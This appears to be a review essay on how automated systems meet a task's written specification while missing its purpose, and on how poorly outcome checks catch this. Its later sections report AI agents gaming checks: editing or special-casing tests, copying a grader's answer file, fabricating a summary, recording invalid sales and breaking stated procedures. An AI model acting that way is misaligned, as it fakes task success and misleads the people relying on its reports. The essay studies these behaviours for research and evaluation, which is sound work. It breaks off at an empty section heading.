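# Specification and intent in automated pipelines: how rules are met while their purpose is missed, and how well outcome checks detect it

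## Specifications, intent and the checks between them

People give tasks to automated systems in writing, as a prompt, a list of rules, a set of tests or a scoring function. This written statement is the specification. The intent is what the person wants from the task, including anything they didn't write down. Even when the specification is a single line, a result can meet it and miss the intent. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], a reader can satisfy this request by keeping one copy of every number and returning [1,2,3,4], or by dropping every number that occurs more than once and returning [1,3,4].

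A language model typically answers this request with one line of Python that keeps the first copy of each number. The program runs and looks right, but it is wrong for a user who wanted the 2 removed entirely. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Adding two assertions would close the gap here. The first would require every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, and the second would require every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. Researchers have methods for generating such assertions, but only the user can tell whether they are the right ones, because a specification can be checked only against what the user intended.

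Software teams had gaps between specification and intent long before AI, and colleagues mostly filled them. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, describe a developer who reads a work order with little detail, remembers earlier discussions and can ask colleagues. An AI agent has its training and the text supplied for the task. It can ask the person prompting it, but in a team that person often doesn't know the answer. The agent then guesses or ignores whatever is unresolved, and the result still looks complete. The argument is based on experience at one company of about fifty people, and the paper does not measure how often agents guess wrong.

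### From intent to acceptance

Suppose an analyst wants only the numbers that occur once in a list, because a repeated number in her data marks a faulty measurement. She writes "remove duplicates" and gives this instruction to a coding agent, an AI model that writes, runs and revises software by itself over many steps. The result is a function, which then goes through a check. A check is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a system's work, from a handful of automatic tests to an expert's reading. If the analyst has written a test that expects [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4], the usual one-line function, which keeps one copy of each number, fails. The agent sees the error, tries again and will probably succeed. If her only test expects [1,2,3] from [1,2,3], the usual function passes on the first attempt and the wrong program goes into use.

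Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe the same cycle as a loop in which a developer or agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. Only the program changes during the loop, not the requirements or the evaluator, so another attempt can correct errors in the program but not in the requirements. Each error message or score also reveals a little more about what the evaluator rewards, so later programs may fit the evaluator better without fitting the intent any better.

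### Four places where intent is lost

A specification can omit a requirement. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever a client saved under a given key. The optimised program had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, because the test values followed a predictable pattern and the program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that the program must store the data clients give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to do so either. The omission in the request to remove duplicates is milder, since one more clause would have made clear which reading was meant.

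A specification can also state something wrongly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, an agent that learned the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the aim. The score was thus a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that was hard to measure directly. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20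 percent higher than human players.

Sometimes a system breaks a rule even though the text is clear. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has since replaced, earned a perfect score on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The benchmark checks the final database and the agent's final communication. An automated tool found at least one breach of the written procedure in 48 of the 58 runs (83 percent). In one common breach, the model sent the customer a message and called a software tool in the same step, which the procedure forbade. Few customers would care about that, so the 83 percent includes trivial violations as well as ones that matter. But the instruction was explicit, and the perfect score did not show that the model had ignored it.

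Finally, the check can cover less than the specification does. Suppose the analyst rewrites her request as "return only the numbers that occur exactly once", which matches her intent. Her test on [1,2,3] still passes the wrong function, because the list contains no repeats and both readings give the same answer. Checks can also require things that aren't in the specification. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which studies tests as training signals for coding agents, found tasks whose tests required a particular typographical error in the output. The team, which develops the Qwen language models, therefore asks whether each task's instruction is clear and whether the tests match it.

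A real failure can involve more than one of these places. The key-value store failure depended on both a missing requirement and tests with predictable values. Adding unpredictable values to the tests would have caught this particular trick, but the requirement would still have been missing. Krentsel and colleagues also have a separate category for wrong assumptions about the environment in which a program will run. In the fourfold division, such an assumption counts as an omission if the specification should have ruled it out, and as a gap in the check if it is in the test data.

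### Outcome checks and process checks

An outcome check covers only the finished result, while a process check covers the steps that led to it. The analyst cares only about the outcome for her function, but for a bank the steps can matter too. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction. The bank wants customers to confirm such reports in writing, so a US regulation obliges it to tell them this and give them the address. One agent passes on the information and the other omits it, but the two dispute records are identical, so a check on the records accepts both. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls the second agent's result "corrupt success".

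Yu and colleagues measured how common this is by running seven models through 120 simulated tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. Of the 840 runs, 69 percent passed the outcome check and 14 percent passed both the outcome and process checks. Adding the process check also changed how the models ranked. Two models tied at 77.5 percent on outcomes, but one passed both checks in 22 percent of its runs and the other in 13 percent.

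The size of that gap depends heavily on the process check, which fails a whole run if even one minor item fails. In a side experiment, GPT-5.4 was allowed to submit forms itself, whereas normally the surrounding software submits them once the customer has confirmed. The share of runs passing both checks fell from 21 percent to under 1 percent, then rose back to 18 percent when the researchers left out the submission checks. An AI judge also supplies part of each verdict. On 120 runs that an expert reviewed, the judge agreed with the expert 88 percent of the time, but the expert would have passed only about 70 percent of the runs that the judge passed. The researchers had also used these runs to tune the judge, so its agreement on new runs could be lower.

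So process checks also make mistakes, and any check can make two kinds. A false pass is a result that the check accepts although it does not fulfil the intent. (Yu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a run with a good outcome and a faulty process.) A false rejection is a result that the check rejects although it fulfils the intent. For example, a program that compares text marks "0.5" as wrong if the answer key has "1/2". Much of the literature calls these false positives and false negatives.

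### Gaming, bugs and wrongly learned goals

The boat is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. When the score is also a training signal, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking. An unexpected solution does not prove gaming. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped to win the game, and they concede that no objective method separates the two kinds of surprise. The difference lies in the designer's intent, which the specification records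 only incompletely.

DeepMind (2019) wrote that, to a programmer, a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. The boat had no bug in this sense, because it did exactly what its reward called for. But a bug that a check misses also produces a false pass, so bugs and reward hacking can look alike from outside. Krentsel and colleagues separate them by asking whether the fault raised the score. If two parts of a program interfere with each other only under rare timing, and the tests miss it, the fault is a bug. If an agent removes the locks that prevent such interference because the program then runs faster, and the evaluator measures speed, the same fault is reward hacking. On this account, selection by score is enough to produce reward hacking, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone.

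A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the standard example, a game in which an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. In training, the coin usually lay at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go there and training had not distinguished that goal from collecting the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the agent pursues the unintended goal competently and that the failure shows only in new situations. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent can learn the wrong goal "even if the reward function is perfectly specified".

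Whether the coin game had a correct specification is open to dispute. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so designers who nearly always put the coin in one spot specified the task badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly traces such failures to specifications that fit several goals on the training data. If the specification is only the written statement of the task, the coin rule was right and the fault lay in what the agent learned from it. This narrower meaning has a practical advantage because it helps identify the repair. A new reward would fix the boat, but rewording the coin agent's reward would not help, because that agent needs levels with the coin in other places.

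### What a pass rate measures

Most figures about automated systems are pass rates, and a pass rate mixes the quality of the work with the errors of the check. Let p be the share of results that fulfil the intent, r the share of those good results that the check wrongly rejects, and f the share of the bad results that it wrongly accepts. Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.6, r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 results contains 600 good ones, of which the check accepts 480, and 400 bad ones, of which it accepts 40. The pass rate is 52 percent, below the true success rate of 60 percent, and 92 percent of the passes are good. If the system then learns to exploit the check, so that f rises to 0.5 with p and r unchanged, the check still accepts 480 good results but now accepts 200 bad ones. The pass rate rises to 68 percent although the true success rate is still 60 percent,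 and only 71 percent of the passes are good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for AI models that mark answers, and show that the score is too high when p is below f/(f + r) and too low when p is above it. In the example, that threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.71 once the system exploits the check, so the score goes from too low to too high. If r and f are known, subtracting f from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − r − f gives the true rate. In the first case, this is (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.6. Evaluators estimate r and f from a sample marked by hand, and these estimates go out of date. An evaluator who measured f = 0.1 before the system learned to exploit the check would adjust the observed 68 percent to 83 percent, further from the true 60 percent.

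*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports measurements of r and f on a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. For a system with a true success rate of 60 percent, the formula gives a score of 54 percent with the rule-based checker and 64 percent with the AI model, so the less accurate checker produces the higher score.

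The value of f also changes when a system trains against the check. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-pass rate rose to nearly 1 within about fifty training steps, after which almost every answer earned a reward and learning stalled. Another accepted anything containing the word "python", and true success fell to almost nothing as the model began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number for its output. Checkers that erred at random mostly just slowed training. Because the researchers planted these flaws, the experiment does not show how often real checks contain flaws that a model will find. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from the wider literature that whether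 a system can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start.

Retrying does not make up for a faulty check either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a system that makes many independent attempts at a task and submits one that the check accepts. With the original numbers, the chance of a sound, accepted result is 48 percent with one attempt, 71 percent with two and 82 percent with three. More attempts bring it closer to 92 percent, the share of passes that are sound, but never above it. The problem is worse when tasks differ in difficulty, as real ones do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that easy programming problems are solved within a few attempts and that false passes are more likely among the hard ones left over. If p is 0.1 on those, with r and f as before, 17 percent of attempts pass and fewer than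 half of the passes are sound.

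## Theoretical arguments for why a rule can be met while its purpose is missed

Software engineers, economists and machine-learning theorists have all argued that better drafting would not eliminate false passes, because careless drafting is not their only cause. Their arguments start from different premises and have different weak points.

### Hidden assumptions about the world

A lift passenger wants the car to stop level with the floor. The computer that controls the lift can't see the car or move it directly. It reads sensors and switches a motor on and off, and whether the car then stops in the right place also depends on the motor, the cable and the brake. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, generalises from this example. Customers want something to be true of the world outside the machine, but programmers decide only what the machine does with its inputs and outputs.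 Assumptions about how the world behaves have to connect the two. Jackson worked out the relation with Pamela Zave, and later authors call it the satisfaction argument:

S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement of what should be true in the world. It corresponds to whatever part of the intent someone has put into words. S is the specification of what the machine does, and K is what the engineers assume about the world. (Jackson's paper uses E, for environment, instead of K.) ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K together, but not from S alone.

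In Jackson's lift, the sensor for a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops, the same controller will stop it 3.75 inches above the floor. The controller still meets its specification S, but the assumption K about how the lift behaves is now false, so the requirement R is no longer met.

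Something similar happened when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993. An airliner slows partly with spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are needed on the runway but are dangerous if they open fully in flight, so a computer has to determine whether the aircraft has landed. The A320's computer relied on how far the landing-gear legs were compressed. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, from the official investigation, describes a very light touchdown in which the left leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers and reversers deployed about nine seconds late. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, the wheel brakes became effective only 13 seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Two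 of the 70 people on board died.

The requirement, R, was that the aircraft could brake once it was on the runway. The specification, S, was to release the spoilers and reversers once the legs compressed, and the assumption, K, was that an aircraft on the runway compresses its legs. K was false for nine seconds, and nothing in this account points to a malfunction in the computer. Another cause was that the aircraft came in fast. The crew had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the flight manual told pilots to add speed after such a warning.

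Engineers can write K down and test it, as Jackson recommends. His example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel in 1979 indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not where the valve was. The designers would have been less likely to make this mistake if they had defined "shut" as a state of the valve itself. But while engineers can keep adding to the list of assumptions, they have no way to show that it is complete. Jackson says that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. K must also describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, when people may have changed their habits because of it.

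Another objection is that an assumption that sometimes fails may be acceptable if it fails rarely enough. The A320's assumption had presumably held on nearly every earlier landing. The formula doesn't account for how often an assumption fails. R either follows from S and K or it doesn't, so an assumption that fails once in ten million landings breaks the deduction just as much as one that fails once in ten.

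### Background that nobody writes down

The satisfaction argument takes R as given, but people leave things out of R because they seem too obvious to mention. In a 1987 book on AI, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores imagine someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The person is told yes but can't find any, because the water is in the cells of an eggplant. Asking for drinking water would rule out the eggplant, but not an ice tray or a bottle that belongs to a flatmate.

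*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a 2026 essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, argues that every request depends on conditions the speaker doesn't state, and that nobody could list them all. It proposes measuring how often AI agents miss what the speaker meant, by asking whether they did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

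This "Genie coefficient" would cover two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent follows the literal request but not what the user meant, such as buying a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. In the second, an agent gets the user what they wanted by unacceptable means, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a sold-out flight. An outcome check that looked only for a booking would pass the second agent. To find both kinds, testers would give the same request in several contexts that call for different actions, and would include some tasks with no honest solution. They would weight each failure by the harm it could do. They would also have to score useful work, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect result. The coefficient is still a proposal, and the essay reports no measurements.

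Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, contrast real contracts with an ideal one that specifies what happens in every possible state of the world. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee every contingency, drafting terms for the ones they do foresee can cost more than it is worth, and courts can't verify some facts at a reasonable cost. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each reason in reward function design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and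 largely unavoidable".

They also draw on economics to argue that adding an accurate criterion to an AI system's scoring function can make its work worse if the criterion covers only the part of the job that is easy to measure. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is hard, paying for the measured part draws effort away from the other. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore argued that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, which would encourage them to teach to the test.

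The main objection to this argument is that people fill such gaps all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A worker paid for each box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and if she ignores it she may lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for the vase. Incomplete wording therefore causes a failure only when the system cannot or does not supply the missing term.

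This was a safe assumption about a robot guided only by a numerical reward. It is much weaker for language models, which learn about human customs from a vast amount of human writing. A capable model in charge of the robot would probably steer round the vase without being told to. But general knowledge is not enough when the right action depends on facts about a particular room and the people in it, which a model may have no access to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes may contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case the vase is unimportant. Or the vase may be sacred to those same people.

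A model can also fill a gap in the task description with a convenient premise. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, use the satisfaction argument to describe this. They distinguish a design that meets a requirement given what the task description states from one that meets it only given what the agent has come to believe. In one task, a function had to repair the failed fields of a record with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already in order. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered changing only the failed fields, which would have met the requirement as written. It then settled on merging in all the new data, which could overwrite good fields, and wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests. The design met the requirement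 only on a loose reading of "preserving" that the task's wording didn't support.

One example doesn't show how often models do this, or how often they fill in an incomplete request correctly without anyone noticing the gap. The contract argument shows that gaps in wording are normal, but how a particular system handles them is an empirical question.

### Pressure on a proxy

A further difficulty arises when people use a score to choose or train a system. Goodhart's law, usually credited to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned a version of it into mathematics. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Each policy π has an expected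 total reward J(π), and there are two such totals, one for the true reward and one for the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but lowers the quantity it was meant to represent. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two reward functions are unhackable.

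Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms.

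The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The second robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A constant reward is useless for training, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly hardly simplifies the true reward. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation.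 Each reward function therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Random policies make such small changes possible, for example giving up the kitchen for half an attic. The theorem also covers policies that already score close to the maximum, so considering only those doesn't help.

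*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to agents that plan or train inside a model of the world, such as a simulator, where the reward is right but the model predicts the consequences of actions slightly wrongly. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, such a model will almost unavoidably rank some policy above another that does better in reality. This connects the theorem with the false assumptions in K. An agent that optimises against a false assumption may seek out the cases where the assumption fails, because those cases can look best inside the model. An unusual case, such as a very light landing, may then come up more often than an engineer hopes.

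### Objections to the theorem

The definition of hackability sets a very demanding standard for a safe proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if it does almost no harm or involves a policy that no training process would ever reach. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do a lot of good. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would get few points for it, but missing that policy when training for clean dishes is not a concern.

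Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs also exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. Every true reward then has a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a preference. The rankings differ only in ties, as when the attic-and-bedroom proxy gives no reward for the kitchen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two non-constant rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

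This reply guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, not that the designer has found it. With three rooms and no randomness, rewarding two rooms was safe and rewarding one was not, but the designer would have needed to know the owner's true values to tell which was safe. A guarantee for a small set of policies also covers only those policies. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the best one under that proxy and a fixed reference policy. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't cover the other policies that training may pass through.

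### How much harm optimisation does

The theorem establishes that a harmful switch exists, but not how much harm it does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses the size of the harm when a proxy leaves something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. The system keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. If it settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources left there could still have raised the proxy.

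Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose the service starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and quality, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and quality, has risen steadily from 2 to 14.1, but the designers are worse off than at the start.

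Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under certain conditions. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute adds less value, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. Another is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. This condition fails in the example worked here, where nothing falls below zero, so the loss stops growing. The proof also assumes that the system never stops optimising and that the person never changes the proxy.

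A proxy that omits nothing can still mislead if it is noisy. Suppose an evaluator picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidate results, where each score is the true value plus an error. Suppose also that value and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is then about 3.5. Because value and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's expected true value is only about 1.8. That is far better than a random pick, which averages 0, but an evaluator who could see the true values would average about 2.5.

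More candidates still help in this case, but they eventually do harm when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning occasionally enormous. In the last column of the table, the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and the true values are unchanged.

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner, normal errors | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, Cauchy errors |
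|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | under 0.001 |

With Cauchy errors, the highest score among 100 candidates is typically around 46. True values hardly ever exceed 4, so nearly all of that score must be error, and it is almost useless as a measure of the candidate's quality. Picking the higher scorer of two candidates is then better than picking the highest scorer of 100. This result depends on the errors having heavier tails than the true values. If the true values had the heavier tails, a very high score would usually reflect a high true value. The errors also can't be heavy-tailed when a score has both an upper and a lower limit, as with marks out of ten, but points in a game and the throughput of a database have no upper limit.

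These examples also support the reply that weak optimisation may do no harm. The recommendation service improved until its attributes were equal, and choosing between two candidates helped even with Cauchy errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that small gains on the proxy are real gains if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the system wastes no resources. Designers can continue making such gains if they keep replacing the proxy as priorities shift. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the true value peaks. Finding that peak requires measuring the true value, which the proxy replaced.

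Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that a switch of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training will produce such a switch. They say themselves that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and mention an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The definition of hackability doesn't predict which five, or how much true reward each would lose. That depends on which policies training reaches and how large the proxy's errors are there, and researchers have to measure both. *The Verification Horizon* therefore reads too much into the theory when it cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that reward hacking is an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Its conclusion that developers must keep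 rebuilding their checks as systems improve may still be good advice.

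## Experiments that set the wording of a task against its purpose

To see whether a system will game a check, researchers build tasks in which it can pass the check without serving the task's purpose. An ordinary pass rate doesn't show which passes are honest, so some experimenters make an honest pass impossible. Every pass is then false, and the pass rate measures how often the system games the check. Others leave an honest route open beside an easier, unwanted one. They then need a log of the system's steps, or a second score that it can't see, to find out which route it took. Most of these studies call the unwanted choice cheating.

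### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real open-source software), and used an AI model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version of each task, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 where the correct count is 2. In the other, a new test contradicts a correct one. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task that could be passed with the original correct repair or with no repair at all, which left 349 tasks. They also used 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which they did not screen in this way.

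The agents were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which a test had one wrong value. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer only for that test. GPT-5 passed just 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, but this result isn't directly comparable because the LiveCodeBench agents had no tools and so couldn't edit the tests, whereas the SWE-bench agents could.

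Newer models differ more sharply. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Ozer and Nti had earlier asked these models and two others what they would do in dilemmas at work. Answering as themselves, the seven models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose one, so its answers did not predict its behavior on the programming tasks.

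### Shortcuts outside programming, and beside an honest route

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings, five of them outside programming, for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry setting, one of the files is empty, and the checking program accepts any answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

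In a customer-service setting, the model should give every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. If it omits the link in 30 percent of angry conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones, it scores 20 percent. This comparison detects a bias that no single conversation would reveal. But negative differences count as zero, so chance variation alone can give an unbiased model a score above zero.

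All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on tasks that always have an honest solution. The models process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct files. The benchmark uses a hidden calculation to check whether the result is correct and fixed rules to find shortcuts in the log of commands. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, but it came across a file of precomputed answers belonging to the grading software and copied them. An outcome check would have accepted the result because it was correct, and only the record of o3's steps revealed the shortcut. The rate of shortcuts ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

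Those rates are much lower than most of the rates on impossible tasks, perhaps because honest work could also succeed. But *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1 percent of the runs by seven agents counted as reward hacking, even though the shortcuts were optional. The rate probably depends a good deal on how easy a shortcut is to notice and use.

Task difficulty also affects cheating, although the studies seem to disagree about the direction. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts as they were, all 13 models took them more often. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rates for the two Claude models rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, increases too small to be reliable for either model alone. Zhong and colleagues, however, found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both results can be right.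 If an honest solution exists, extra difficulty makes the shortcut look easier by comparison. On an impossible task, honest work never passes, so extra difficulty mainly makes it harder to cheat, since even a cheat takes some understanding of the software.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of this reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they had a chance to game the specification. Thaman found a wider gap between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9 percent. The two share a base model, but all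 their later training differs, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the gap.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did the training themselves. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small board-like environments, into text that a language model can read. Several environments have two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. One of these, Boat Race, is a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent is meant to travel round a circuit and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn them by stepping back and forth over a single tile.

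Before training, four Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward. After training, the two larger ones had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0, though the largest had not finished training when the budget ran out. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model without this training, completed laps and scored 24 observed and 48 hidden. The observed reward was thus nearly the same for racing as for shuffling on the spot. The small models started shuffling right away, and training reinforced it. They never tried a lap, so training had no laps to reinforce.

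A hidden score can also be wrong. In an environment that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned close to the maximum hidden reward. But its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile that triggers the switch-off for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose.

### Agents that see one another's work

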